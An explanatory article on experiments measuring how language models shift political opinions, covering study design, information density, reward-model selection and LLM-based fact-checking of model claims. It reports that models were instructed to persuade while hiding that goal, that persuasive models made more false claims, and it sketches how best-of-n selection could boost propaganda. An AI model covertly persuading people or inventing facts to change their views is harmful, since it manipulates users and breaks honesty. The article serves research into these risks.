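# Persuasiveness and factual accuracy in language model persuasion

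## How experiments measure persuasion by language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can shift people's political opinions in a conversation of a few minutes. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that some of the instructions and training methods that make the models more persuasive also make them state more facts and get more of those facts wrong. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model to persuade people of something true, such as that a vaccine is safe. If the most persuasive version also makes the most factual errors, whether they should use it depends partly on what the experiments measured.

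### Models, prompts and post-training

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, which it learns to do in a first round of training on a very large body of text. Any later training is called post-training. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and it can also serve narrower aims, such as making the model more persuasive. Two versions of a model can therefore be the same size but behave differently. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they treat as equal in scale and different only in post-training.

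A prompt is the text that a model receives when someone uses it. The person chatting may see only part of it, because whoever runs the chatbot can place instructions ahead of the conversation. In this study, the model had instructions to persuade the person to adopt a particular political position, to strengthen the agreement of anyone who already held it, and not to reveal this goal. Anyone can write a prompt in a few minutes, whereas post-training requires data and computing power.

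### Random assignment and the control group

If people who chatted with a persuasive model later favoured a policy more than people who did not, that alone would be weak evidence that the model had persuaded them. Those who chose to chat might have been more open to the policy from the start, or that week's news might have changed everybody's views.

Researchers randomly assign who gets the persuasive conversation. If the groups are large, they will be about equal in age, party loyalty and stubbornness, as well as in traits that nobody recorded. If the groups' average opinions afterwards differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the conversation.

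The control group does not get the persuasive conversation, and what its members do instead affects the result. In the main study, most of them also chatted with a language model, but about a harmless topic (dogs, cats, working from home, paper books or iPhones). In the first of the three studies, a fifth of the control group read a short non-political text instead. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how models influence their users' views, had its control group chat about travel. Half of its topics concerned AI chatbots, so merely talking to one could have changed people's views.

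A control chat also has to avoid the issue being studied, because a model can shift opinions without being told to persuade, as happened in the voice conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026). Opinions hardly changed in the control group, which had no conversation with a model, and the correlation between people's ratings before and after was 0.94.

### The design of the main study

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant went through the same steps:

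1. The participant wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world. A model screened out incoherent answers.
2. A computer picked a political issue at random. The participant rated their agreement with a stance on it and explained their view in writing.
3. Chance then settled whether they would talk with a persuading model, read a persuasive message or join the control group. For those who talked with a persuading model, it also settled which model they got and which persuasion strategy the prompt prescribed.
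4. After the conversation they rated the same stance again, and a closing page explained that the model had been trying to persuade them.

The prompts covered eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, and an information prompt, which told the model to persuade by presenting a lot of facts and evidence. Each conversation had to last two to ten turns, with a turn defined as one message from the person and one reply. Participants earned their fixed fee after two turns, but the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

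The 19 models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced available in May 2025. None of them is current, so the study's figures describe an earlier generation of models.

The researchers took ten of the 707 issues from polls by the company YouGov. They built the other 697 from YouGov's list of topics and from stances that GPT-4o wrote for fifteen policy areas, then filtered the list by hand. They describe the set as politically balanced, although by their own classification 49 percent of the 697 lean towards Labour and 31 percent towards the Conservatives.

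The headline sample of 76,977 is the total for the three studies (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants), but many people took part in more than one, so it represents 42,357 different people. This does not bias comparisons within a study, because returning participants were randomly spread across the groups. However, a good share of the people in the later studies had already read a page explaining that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

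Dropouts are a more serious threat to this kind of experiment, because groups that started out alike can become different if one loses more people. Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after assignment and before the final rating, and dropout rates differed between groups. In one study, 10.6 percent of the people talking to the smallest model left, compared with 3.1 percent of the control group. The researchers reran their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion. The effect of the most persuasive model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, fell only from 11.8 to 11.5 points, and the other main results also held.

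### What a persuasive effect is

Participants answered three questions about each stance on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second answer so that a high number always meant agreement, then combined the three into one score.

The persuasive effect is the average opinion of people who talked with the persuading model minus the average opinion of the control group, both measured after the conversations. In an invented example, 200 people rate a plan to close a town centre to cars, and their average rating is 50. Half of them talk with a model that argues for the plan, and their average rises to 61. The other half, the control group, talk about dogs, and their average rises to 52, perhaps because answering the questions the first time made them think about the plan. The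 persuasive effect is 61 − 52 = 9 points. The full 11-point rise would overstate the effect, because the control group's average rose 2 points without any persuasion.

In practice the two groups never start from exactly the same average, so the researchers fit an equation that allows for each person's first rating:

opinion after = *a* + *b* × conversation + *c* × opinion before

Here "conversation" is 1 for someone who talked with the persuading model and 0 for someone in the control group, and *b* is the persuasive effect. Including the earlier opinion makes the estimate of *b* more precise, because most of the variation in final ratings comes from differences in earlier opinions.

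An average does not show how the change was distributed. An average change of nine points could mean that everyone moved by nine points, or that 15 people in 100 moved by 60 points and the rest did not move. It does not mean that nine percent of people switched from one side to the other.

The persuasive effect averaged 9.4 points across all the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. It averaged 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the stance beforehand, partly because they had more room to move, since someone who starts at 90 can rise by at most ten points. The effect also varied widely between models. Without training for persuasion, it was 1.2 points for the smallest model, too small to distinguish confidently from zero, and 11.8 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

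Newer models do somewhat better in the same kind of test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, again had people in the UK rate policy stances before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, with a neutral chat as the control. Their experiments included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. In the first experiment, the AI systems had an effect of about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The 2026 study used only the information prompt, the strongest of the eight. Earlier models reached 10.6 points with that prompt, which makes 10.6 a fairer comparison than the earlier average of 9.4.

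### Conversation against a static message

Some participants in the main study read a single persuasive message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o wrote these messages in the first study, and GPT-4.5 wrote them in the third. GPT-4o's messages moved opinion by 6.1 points, and conversations with it moved opinion 2.94 points more than that. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.60 points.

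Hackenburg and colleagues express these gains as percentages of the static effect, reporting that conversation was 41 percent more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52 percent more for GPT-4.5. The 52 percent figure follows from the numbers they print, but the 41 percent figure does not quite, since 2.94 divided by 6.1 is about 48 percent. Both gains are about three points on the 100-point scale.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of back-and-forth conversation, because several turns with a chatbot take longer than reading 200 words and usually show the person more text. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four chatbots with human campaign advertisements in an experiment with 12,988 people. On immigration, one of its two issues, every chatbot moved opinion more than the advertisements did. Such advertisements run for a minute or less,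 so length and format may also account for part of that difference.

Conversation's lead over the static message in the main study was also short-lived. When the researchers surveyed participants from the first study again a month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. According to the supplement, the static message's effect had dropped from 6.1 points to 3.0, and the conversation's from 8.8 to 3.2. The two formats were then about level, though both estimates are rough because fewer people answered the second time.

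All these numbers come from paid volunteers who were not representative of the UK population, although weighting them to match the census on age, sex and education barely changed the results. A larger concern is that these people had agreed to take a survey, and nobody knows how many would choose to spend nine minutes discussing tax or transport with a chatbot in ordinary life.

### Claims and conclusions

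Most of the 707 issues are policy stances. Two of the ten from YouGov are that the UK should let police use live facial recognition in public spaces, and that it should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if this makes food, fuel and housing more expensive. Stances like these are neither true nor false. Two people can agree on every relevant fact and still disagree about police use of facial recognition, because one cares more about privacy and the other about crime.

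The statements a model makes to support a stance can include fact-checkable claims, which someone can look up. For example, a model might argue for facial recognition by stating that a trial in a certain city led to a certain number of arrests. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted claims of this kind from the conversations and had a second model rate their accuracy. Professional fact-checkers tested that model's ratings on a sample. The resulting accuracy figures therefore describe the supporting claims, not the conclusions. The measure of persuasion doesn't account for accuracy either, so a nine-point shift in someone's view counts the same whether the statistic that caused it was sound or invented.

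This distinction matters for the vaccine campaign. Evidence can support or refute the conclusion that a vaccine is safe, and a model could argue for it with a real trial result or a made-up one. The experiments on policy stances measured how often these models made false claims when arguing as hard as they could for positions that no fact settles. The rate might be lower where the evidence clearly favours one side, since a model would have more true claims to use, but the main study did not test this.

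## Information density and the methods that raise it

Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of fact-checkable claims in a persuasive conversation its information density. Conversations averaged 5.6 such claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with a different prompt. The methods that raised persuasion most also tended to raise information density, and the researchers conclude that the additional claims are a large part of why the methods work. Much of the evidence supports this conclusion, but some of the gains look too big for the additional claims to explain.

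### What the measure counts

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the persuading models' 668,823 messages, so at least three in ten messages contained no claims. Two professional fact-checkers then counted the claims in 198 messages. The correlation between their counts and GPT-4o's was 0.87, out of a maximum of 1. This probably overstates the agreement a little, because the researchers chose messages spread evenly from zero to ten claims, and messages with very different numbers of claims are easier to rank correctly than messages with similar numbers.

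Despite its name, information density is the total number of claims in a conversation, not the number per word. A model that makes 20 claims in 3,000 words scores twice as high as one that makes ten claims in 300 words, although the shorter conversation has five times as many claims per word. Longer conversations usually score higher because they have room for more claims, so it is hard to tell whether length or information density caused the persuasion.

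The count also doesn't measure how good an argument is or whether its claims are true. A model might argue for assisted dying by saying that adults should be free to decide how their lives end. Many people would find that the best argument of all, but it adds nothing to the count because it can't be fact-checked. A statistic about the number of hospices in Kent would add one, even if it were false or irrelevant.

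After the conversation, participants also rated how much they felt they had learned, on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings can differ from the claim counts, because someone may feel well informed after a fluent chat with few facts, or hear 25 statistics and take in none of them. When Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analysis with the ratings in place of the claim counts, conversations rated more informative were again more persuasive. That makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a quirk in GPT-4o's counting. However, participants gave the ratings just after the persuasion, and someone who has changed their mind may assume that they must have learned something.

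### How much each method added

The main study compared several ways of making a model more persuasive, with these gains in points:

| Change | Compared with | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) | August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Reward-model selection, open models | Same models without it | +2.32 |
| Information prompt | Plain prompt | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in first training | Projected from the trend across models | +1.59 |
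| Reward-model selection, developers' own models | Same models without it | +0.63 |
| Personalization | Same approach without personal details | +0.43 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | Same models without it | +0.26 (could be chance) |

Anyone can download and retrain open models, such as Meta's Llama. Companies post-train their own models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, in ways outsiders can't see, so nobody outside OpenAI can say what produced the largest gain in the table.

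### The eight prompts

The eight prompts told the model to do the following:

- Plain: be as persuasive as possible, with no particular strategy.
- Information: present many high-quality facts and a lot of evidence.
- Storytelling: share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative.
- Norms: show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree with the stance.
- Moral reframing: connect the stance to the person's own moral values.
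- Deep canvassing: draw out the person's views and listen to them before arguing.
- Debate: combine rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament.
- Mega: choose freely among all these strategies, or use none of them.

The information prompt was the most persuasive, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the plain prompt. (The difference is 2.26 points, not the 2.29 in the table, because the researchers weighted the studies separately for each figure.) The second most persuasive prompt beat the plain prompt by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, both well-known persuasion techniques, did worse than the plain prompt, which gave the model no strategy.

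The results fit better with research showing that new information moves most people somewhat in its direction, whatever they believed before, than with the theory of motivated reasoning. That theory holds that people dismiss facts that clash with their political identity, so a persuader should appeal to their values or their group instead. Many political psychologists would have expected facts to do badly. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told the news agency AFP, in a report that Vanguard carried, that the findings "go against the dominant narrative in political psychology".

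The ranking applies to language models that try to follow these strategies in text. It does not show that stories and careful listening fail when people use them. Volunteers developed deep canvassing on doorsteps, where a stranger's patience and sympathy may matter a lot. A chatbot that asks how someone feels about immigration may seem insincere, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may see AI as less empathic.

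### Training a model to persuade

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. The researchers trained two Llama models on the replies in about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. The gain of 0.26 points was so small that it could be due to chance. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a *Nature* commentary (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), lists this kind of training among the methods that mattered more than a model's size, but the figures in the original paper do not support that.

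One possible reason for the failure is that a conversation can end in a big change of opinion for reasons unrelated to what the model wrote. The person might have been easy to persuade, or might have moved the slider carelessly the first time. A model that copies the 9,000 biggest successes therefore copies many conversations that succeeded partly by luck. It also isn't trained on the conversations that failed, so it can't learn how they differ from the successful ones.

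Reward-model selection uses failures as well as successes:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which a model had tried to persuade someone, with a record of how each person's opinion changed.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o, the reward model, to predict that change from the conversation so far.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote several candidate replies at every turn, at least 12 in the second study and 20 in the third.
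4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

The gain comes from keeping only one of every twelve replies, without changing the model that writes them. On the Llama models this added 2.32 points to a persuasive effect of 7.3. It made the smaller Llama, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) as the larger one, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign propaganda office could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without access to the most advanced models, although it would need thousands of recorded conversations to train the reward model.

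Combining the two methods brought no benefit beyond what each gave separately. Reward-model selection had a much smaller effect on the developers' own models. It had no detectable effect in the second study (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63.

Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models write replies that are too alike. If so, the reward model has little to choose between. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Going from 12 candidates to 20 therefore adds only a little to the gain over the average candidate, while halving the spread halves that gain.

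The method can probably persuade more effectively than the experiment showed, because all the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt. Someone who wanted maximum persuasion could generate candidates with a mix of information, storytelling and moral reframing prompts, then use the reward model to select the best one at each turn.

### Larger models and personal details

Researchers often measure the scale of a model by the number of calculations that went into its first training. The models in the main study spanned a range of more than ten thousand to one. When the researchers plotted persuasive effect against scale, they found a trend of this form:

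persuasive effect = *a* + 1.59 × log₁₀(training calculations)

Because the relationship is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same 1.59 points. A model with ten times the training compute of the most advanced ones in the study would gain about 1.6 points over their average of 10.6, and one with a hundred times the compute would gain about 3.2. Both gains are smaller than the 3.50-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal scale.

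The trend was clearest among the open models, where each tenfold increase in scale added 1.83 points. The researchers had given these models identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so they differed mainly in scale. Among the developers' own models, the increase was 0.32 points (margin of error −1.18 to +1.85). GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are probably much larger than GPT-4o, but both were less persuasive than its March 2025 version. Scale may still help these models, but differences in post-training may be hiding the effect. The companies also do not publish the scale of their models, so the researchers relied on outside estimates.

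Personalization gave a smaller gain. The simplest version put the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it in the prompt. Other versions used nine further details, including age, education, party and trust in AI, either in the fine-tuning data or as extra information for the reward model. These approaches added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one. Tailoring can only help if different people respond to different arguments, so the small gain suggests that an argument that works on one person usually works on others too. This fits the success of a prompt that supplies more facts.

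### How far the extra claims explain the gains

Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average number of claims and the average opinion after the conversation for each prompt in each of four rounds of conversations. Prompts that led to more claims also led to more agreement, with a correlation of 0.77. This correlation is very uncertain because there were only eight prompts to compare. Its plausible range runs from almost no relationship (0.09) to an almost perfect one (0.99). Each additional claim went with another 0.30 points of persuasion, a more precise estimate with a range of 0.23 to 0.38.

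Random assignment makes it safe to say that the prompts caused the differences in persuasion, but not that the claims did, because the number of claims was not randomly assigned. The information prompt may also make a model write longer replies, sound more confident, organize its points better or mention more sources, and any of these could change minds. The 0.30 points can be read as the effect of one more claim only if the prompts affected opinion solely through the number of claims, which is hard to believe of instructions as different as "tell stories" and "present evidence".

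With only eight prompts, a single prompt can also strongly affect the result. The information prompt consistently produced the most claims and was the most persuasive, so it pulls up one end of the fitted line. If it was persuasive partly for reasons other than the number of claims, the estimated effect of each claim is too high.

A broader analysis brought in every combination of model, prompt, training method and personalization. The researchers first predicted the average number of claims for each combination, then checked how well that prediction accounted for people's final opinions. They compared the result with two others, a baseline that ignored the combinations and a ceiling that used everything the combinations could predict about opinion change. In effect they calculated:

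share explained = (result with claims − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The predicted number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation that the combinations can explain, or 75 percent for the developers' own models alone. These shares can still be a small part of the total variation in people's final opinions. To take invented numbers, suppose that people's earlier opinions account for 70 percent of the total, and that knowing everything about the combination raises this to 71 percent. If knowing only the predicted number of claims raises it to 70.44 percent, then claims explain 44 percent of what the combinations can explain, but less than half a percentage point of the total. This analysis has the same weakness as the comparison between prompts, since a model that makes more claims may be better in other ways too.

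Reward-model selection raised persuasion without changing the prompt, so it can be used to check the estimate of 0.30 points per claim. On the open models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation and raised persuasion by 2.32 points. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of that gain. At 0.38 points each, the top of the plausible range, they would account for 0.44.

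The third study found a similar result for the developers' own models. Reward-model selection added 0.32 claims, which predicts 0.10 of the 0.80 points gained. The reward model must therefore have selected mostly for something other than the number of claims. It may have selected claims that were more relevant to the person's last message, or arguments that contained no claims.

The number of claims explains the most persuasive conversations much better. The researchers used a statistical model to identify the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the language model, prompt, training method and personalization used in each. These had an average persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed with the stance beforehand. They averaged 22.5 claims, about 17 more than the average conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that predicts a gain of 5.1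 points over the average conversation, and the actual gain was 6.5. Extra claims may well account for most of the difference between an ordinary persuasive chatbot and one built to persuade as strongly as possible. However, the 0.30 estimate came from comparing prompts, and the 500 conversations probably relied heavily on the information prompt, so they are not independent evidence for that estimate.

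### Models that may not use facts

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues removed facts from a model's arguments to test more directly whether facts persuade. According to Vargiu and Nai, more than 2,300 people in the United States exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers instructed the model to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to the person's political preferences. They ran similar experiments on the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

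In the US election, the conversations raised support for the model's candidate by about two or three points. In Massachusetts, the effect on opinions about psychedelics policy reached double digits. AFP's report in Vanguard describes shifts of up to ten points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. The information account would predict this pattern, since most American voters had already heard a lot about Trump and Harris, while few people have a settled opinion on psychedelics policy. Earlier research on human campaigns, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, also found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about.

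When Lin and colleagues told models not to use facts, the models became far less persuasive, according to the AFP report. This is better evidence than the comparison of eight prompts because the instruction targeted facts specifically. But a model that can't give factual answers has to dodge questions such as how a candidate would pay for a tax cut, and people may find it less persuasive because it is evasive. Because the instruction ruled out facts entirely, the result also doesn't show whether a model that already makes 15 claims would persuade more people by making 25.

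The team also classified the models' replies by 27 rhetorical strategies. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of persuasion, while emotional appeals, explicit calls to vote and attempts to answer objections in advance were less common and less persuasive. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so facts persuaded even people who had reason to be wary.

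Most of the claims were accurate, but in every country and with every model the team tested, models that supported right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than models that supported left-leaning ones. All of them had the same instructions to stay factual. Rand told AFP that the likely cause is the models' training data, since several studies have found that right-leaning content on the internet tends to be less accurate.

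### Debaters against a slowed-down AI

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, tried another approach and limited how much the AI could write. Its June version reports that the elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each one, while the AI systems wrote 294 words and began to answer in under a second. If the AI systems' advantage came from delivering more information, it should shrink when they have to write shorter replies.

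The researchers first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive. Of the debaters they invited back, 43 spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards the debaters wrote 19 percent more words per message and made about 1.6 more claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by one point to 9.7 points, but this increase could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

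Then they slowed the AI down. Its replies had to average 51 words and arrive after about 92 seconds. Models do not keep reliably to a word limit, so the researchers reset the target length every day with this formula:

new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the intended average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of conversations completed. If a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51.

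Under these limits the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to +1.6. The same models without the limits were 4.2 points more persuasive. The average number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

When the AI was slowed down, people rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned about 12 points less. Their enjoyment and their sense that the AI understood them fell by only six or seven points, and they found it more human. The unrestricted AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among the better informed. Both findings are consistent with the AI persuading people by telling them things they did not know.

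However, the experiment changed length, speed and the number of claims together. A person who waits a minute and a half for two or three sentences may lose interest, whatever the sentences contain. The slowed-down AI's replies shrank by more than four fifths but its claims by only two thirds, so if the conversations had about as many turns as before, it made nearly twice as many claims per word. It was still less persuasive, so persuasiveness seems to depend on the total information people get, which is what the researchers' measure counts, rather than on the amount per word.

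The tie is some evidence against the idea that the number of claims alone explains persuasiveness. The coached debaters' 1.6 extra claims were an increase of 54 percent, which implies a rise from about three claims per conversation to about four and a half. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. At the earlier estimate of 0.30 points per claim, its seven or so extra claims should have put it about two points ahead, slightly more than the margin of error allows. The debaters' claims seem to have been more persuasive individually, or the debaters persuaded people in ways that counting claims doesn't measure.

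Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues nevertheless found that the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect across their groups of humans and AI systems. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, they could not detect any remaining difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. These are averages for a small number of groups, though, and a close fit across a dozen points does not show what caused the pattern.

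They also used the logarithm of the number of claims, so each of the first few claims in a conversation counts for more than the thirtieth. The effect of the limits also suggests diminishing returns, since 4.2 points for 25 claims is only 0.17 points each. Diminishing returns would help explain the gain from reward-model selection, where the conversations had fewer claims to begin with and each extra one could have been worth more. But even if all of the 4.2 points came from claims, each doubling would be worth only about 2.6 points. Going from the average of 5.6 claims to 6.75 would then add about 0.7 points, less than a third of the 2.32 that the open models gained.

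More information may also work better for changing opinions than for prompting action. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note earlier research in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take real political action. They therefore used a narrower prompt in their own test of behaviour, telling Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children achieves. Participants had a £1 bonus to keep or give away. Those who had talked with the AI gave 17.2 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave 6.4 pence more than the control group. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026 and offered them a new bonus, they could no longer detect an effect on donations.

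The AI systems in the opinion experiments all had the same information prompt, but on average some were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. When a prompt asks for many facts, how many of them are true seems to depend a great deal on the model.

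## Claim accuracy and how it was checked

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check the 466,769 claims in the main study, which would have taken one person more than 40 working years at ten minutes per claim. Their accuracy figures therefore depend on how well that model separates true claims from false ones. Its ratings were close to those of human fact-checkers on a sample of messages, but none of those messages came from the models that made the most claims, and those models matter most for the tradeoff between persuasion and accuracy.

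### From a message to a rating

The conversations are not public, so here is an invented message from a model arguing for high-speed rail: "I understand why local buses matter to you. But the train from London to Manchester still takes over two hours, and Japan opened its first high-speed line in 1964. A 2019 study found that Lille's station raised local wages by 14 percent. Doesn't the North deserve that chance?"

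The message would go through these steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the fact-checkable claims. Its instructions are to leave out anything obvious and to word each claim so that someone could check it without seeing the message. "Lille's station" therefore becomes "the high-speed rail station in Lille, France". The opening sympathy and the closing question drop out, which leaves three claims.
2. A version of GPT-4o that can search the web receives each claim separately. The prompt tells it to rate the claim from 0, for one that is entirely false, to 100, for one that is entirely true. It should draw on what it already knows and on "trustworthy, accurate sources you find online". It must also cite sources and give a short reason.
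3. The researchers count a claim as accurate if its rating is above 50. If the three ratings were 95, 100 and 20, two of the three claims would be accurate, and the average rating would be about 72.

The checking prompt contained no information about which model made the claim or how persuasive the conversation was, so the checker couldn't mark a claim down for coming from a model with a poor reputation.

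The cut-off at 50 makes the results easy to report, but it discards information. A claim rated 51 counts the same as one rated 100, and a claim rated exactly 50, a natural score for a half-truth, counts as inaccurate. The cut-off can also make differences look bigger. In the second study, GPT-3.5's share of accurate claims was 13 percentage points higher than GPT-4.5's, but its average rating was only 10 points higher. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their comparisons of models using average ratings and reached the same conclusions.

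### The overall figures

Across all three studies, the average rating was 77 out of 100, and 81 percent of claims counted as accurate. The other 19 percent amount to about 89,000 claims.

Elsewhere in the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues put the average share of inaccurate claims at 16.0 percent. They don't say how they calculated it, but it may be an average over conversations, which is how they compare models. That can give a different answer from a share of all claims. Take three invented conversations:

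- One contains 20 claims, of which 8 are inaccurate (40 percent).
- One contains 2 claims, both accurate (0 percent inaccurate).
- One contains no claims, so it has no percentage and drops out.

Of the 22 claims, 8 (36 percent) are inaccurate. The average error rate over the two conversations that contain claims is only 20 percent, because the short conversation counts as much as the long one. The inaccurate share of all claims is higher than the average over conversations whenever the conversations with the most claims also have the highest error rates, as was often the case in this study.

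The 16.0 percent figure may also exclude the first round of conversations, which included the smallest and least accurate models. The same passage of the paper gives an average of 5.6 claims per conversation, but 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations is an average of 5.1. The researchers also excluded the first round when they searched for the most persuasive conversations.

Dropping conversations without claims also affects comparisons between prompts. Judging by the observation counts in the supplement, only seven of more than 2,200 conversations with the information prompt in the third study contained no claims, compared with about 26 percent of conversations with the other seven prompts. An accuracy comparison therefore includes almost every information-prompt conversation but only about three quarters of the others. Those three quarters probably include more people who asked factual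 questions, so the two groups may differ in more than the prompt. It is hard to say in which direction this would change the result.

### Agreement with human fact-checkers

The two professional fact-checkers who counted the claims in 198 messages also rated the claims' accuracy. The model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average of their ratings, with a plausible range of 0.79 to 0.88.

The two fact-checkers' ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with each other, lower than the model's correlation with either of them (0.69 and 0.84). Professionals evidently differ about how accurate many of these messages are, so no checker could match both of them perfectly. The model agreed with them about as well as a third professional might have.

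There are still reasons to expect the checker to perform worse on ordinary messages. As with the counts, the researchers chose messages that were evenly spread, here by average rating from 0 to 100, which gives a standard deviation of about 29 points. Ratings of ordinary messages cluster near the top. If their standard deviation were 20 points and the checker's errors were the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.84 to about 0.73. The correlations also compare averages for whole messages, in which errors on individual claims partly cancel out.

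A correlation also can't confirm that 81 percent is the right figure. If the model rated every message 15 points too low, its ratings would correlate just as well with the human ratings, but many accurate claims would fall below the cut-off.

### Errors that shrink or exaggerate differences

An unreliable checker does not necessarily make the tradeoff look worse than it is. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's claims are really inaccurate, that the checker misses a share *m* of those, and that it wrongly marks down a share *f* of the accurate ones. Then:

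share rated inaccurate = *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If *m* were 20 percent and *f* were 10 percent (both invented figures), a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time would appear wrong 17 percent of the time, and one that is wrong 30 percent of the time would appear wrong 31 percent of the time. The real difference of 20 points would be measured as 14. With these error rates, the measured 19 percent would correspond to a true figure of about 13 percent. Checking errors that affect every model equally can therefore distort the overall level, but they make differences between models look smaller. The checker can exaggerate a difference only if it makes more mistakes about one model's claims than about another's.

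Newer research suggests that the general error rate may be substantial. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested reasoning and web-search models on 6,153 claims. In one setting the models received little more than the claim, and in another they also received summaries of relevant articles from the researchers' own retrieval system. As the title indicates, the models needed these summaries to be reliable, even when they could search the web. Hackenburg and colleagues' checker could search but had no such summaries. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) cites the 2025 result and a comparison in which ordinary search engines gave more reliable facts than chatbots.

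The wording of the claims may also make them harder to check. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested models on claims in several languages and found significantly more errors on claims presented as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. The main study's extraction step turns everything into statements of fact. However, according to the same paper, tests on English political claims, like those in the main study, may overstate how reliable models are in general. Both 2025 papers tested checkers from roughly the same period as the main study's checker, so they are a fair guide to that checker's weaknesses but not to those of the best models now available.

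#### Obscure claims

The checking prompt has no option for "unverifiable", so the checking model must give a number even when it finds nothing, and that number may well be low. A persuader that makes 25 claims in a conversation will probably use more obscure facts than one that makes five, since it runs out of well-known ones. The information prompt encourages this with its instruction to "focus on NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of".

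Suppose two models each make 100 claims, of which 90 are true. The checker finds support for all 90 of the first model's true claims but only 75 of the second's, because the second model's facts are more obscure. If it rates the other 15 at 50 or below, the measured accuracy will be 90 percent for the first model and 75 percent for the second, even though they are equally accurate.

But failing to find a source is often good evidence that a claim is false. The Lille study in the sample message is made up, so the checker would be right to give it a low rating after finding no trace. The checker might also wrongly give the study a high rating because the result sounds plausible. A model that invents plausible studies would then look more accurate than it is.

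The checker gave a reason for each rating, so researchers could separate low-rated claims that a source contradicts from those for which the checker found no source. Hackenburg and colleagues don't report how many claims fall into each group. It is reasonable to suspect that low ratings for obscure claims exaggerate the tradeoff between persuasiveness and accuracy, but impossible to say by how much without those counts.

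#### Messages from a single model

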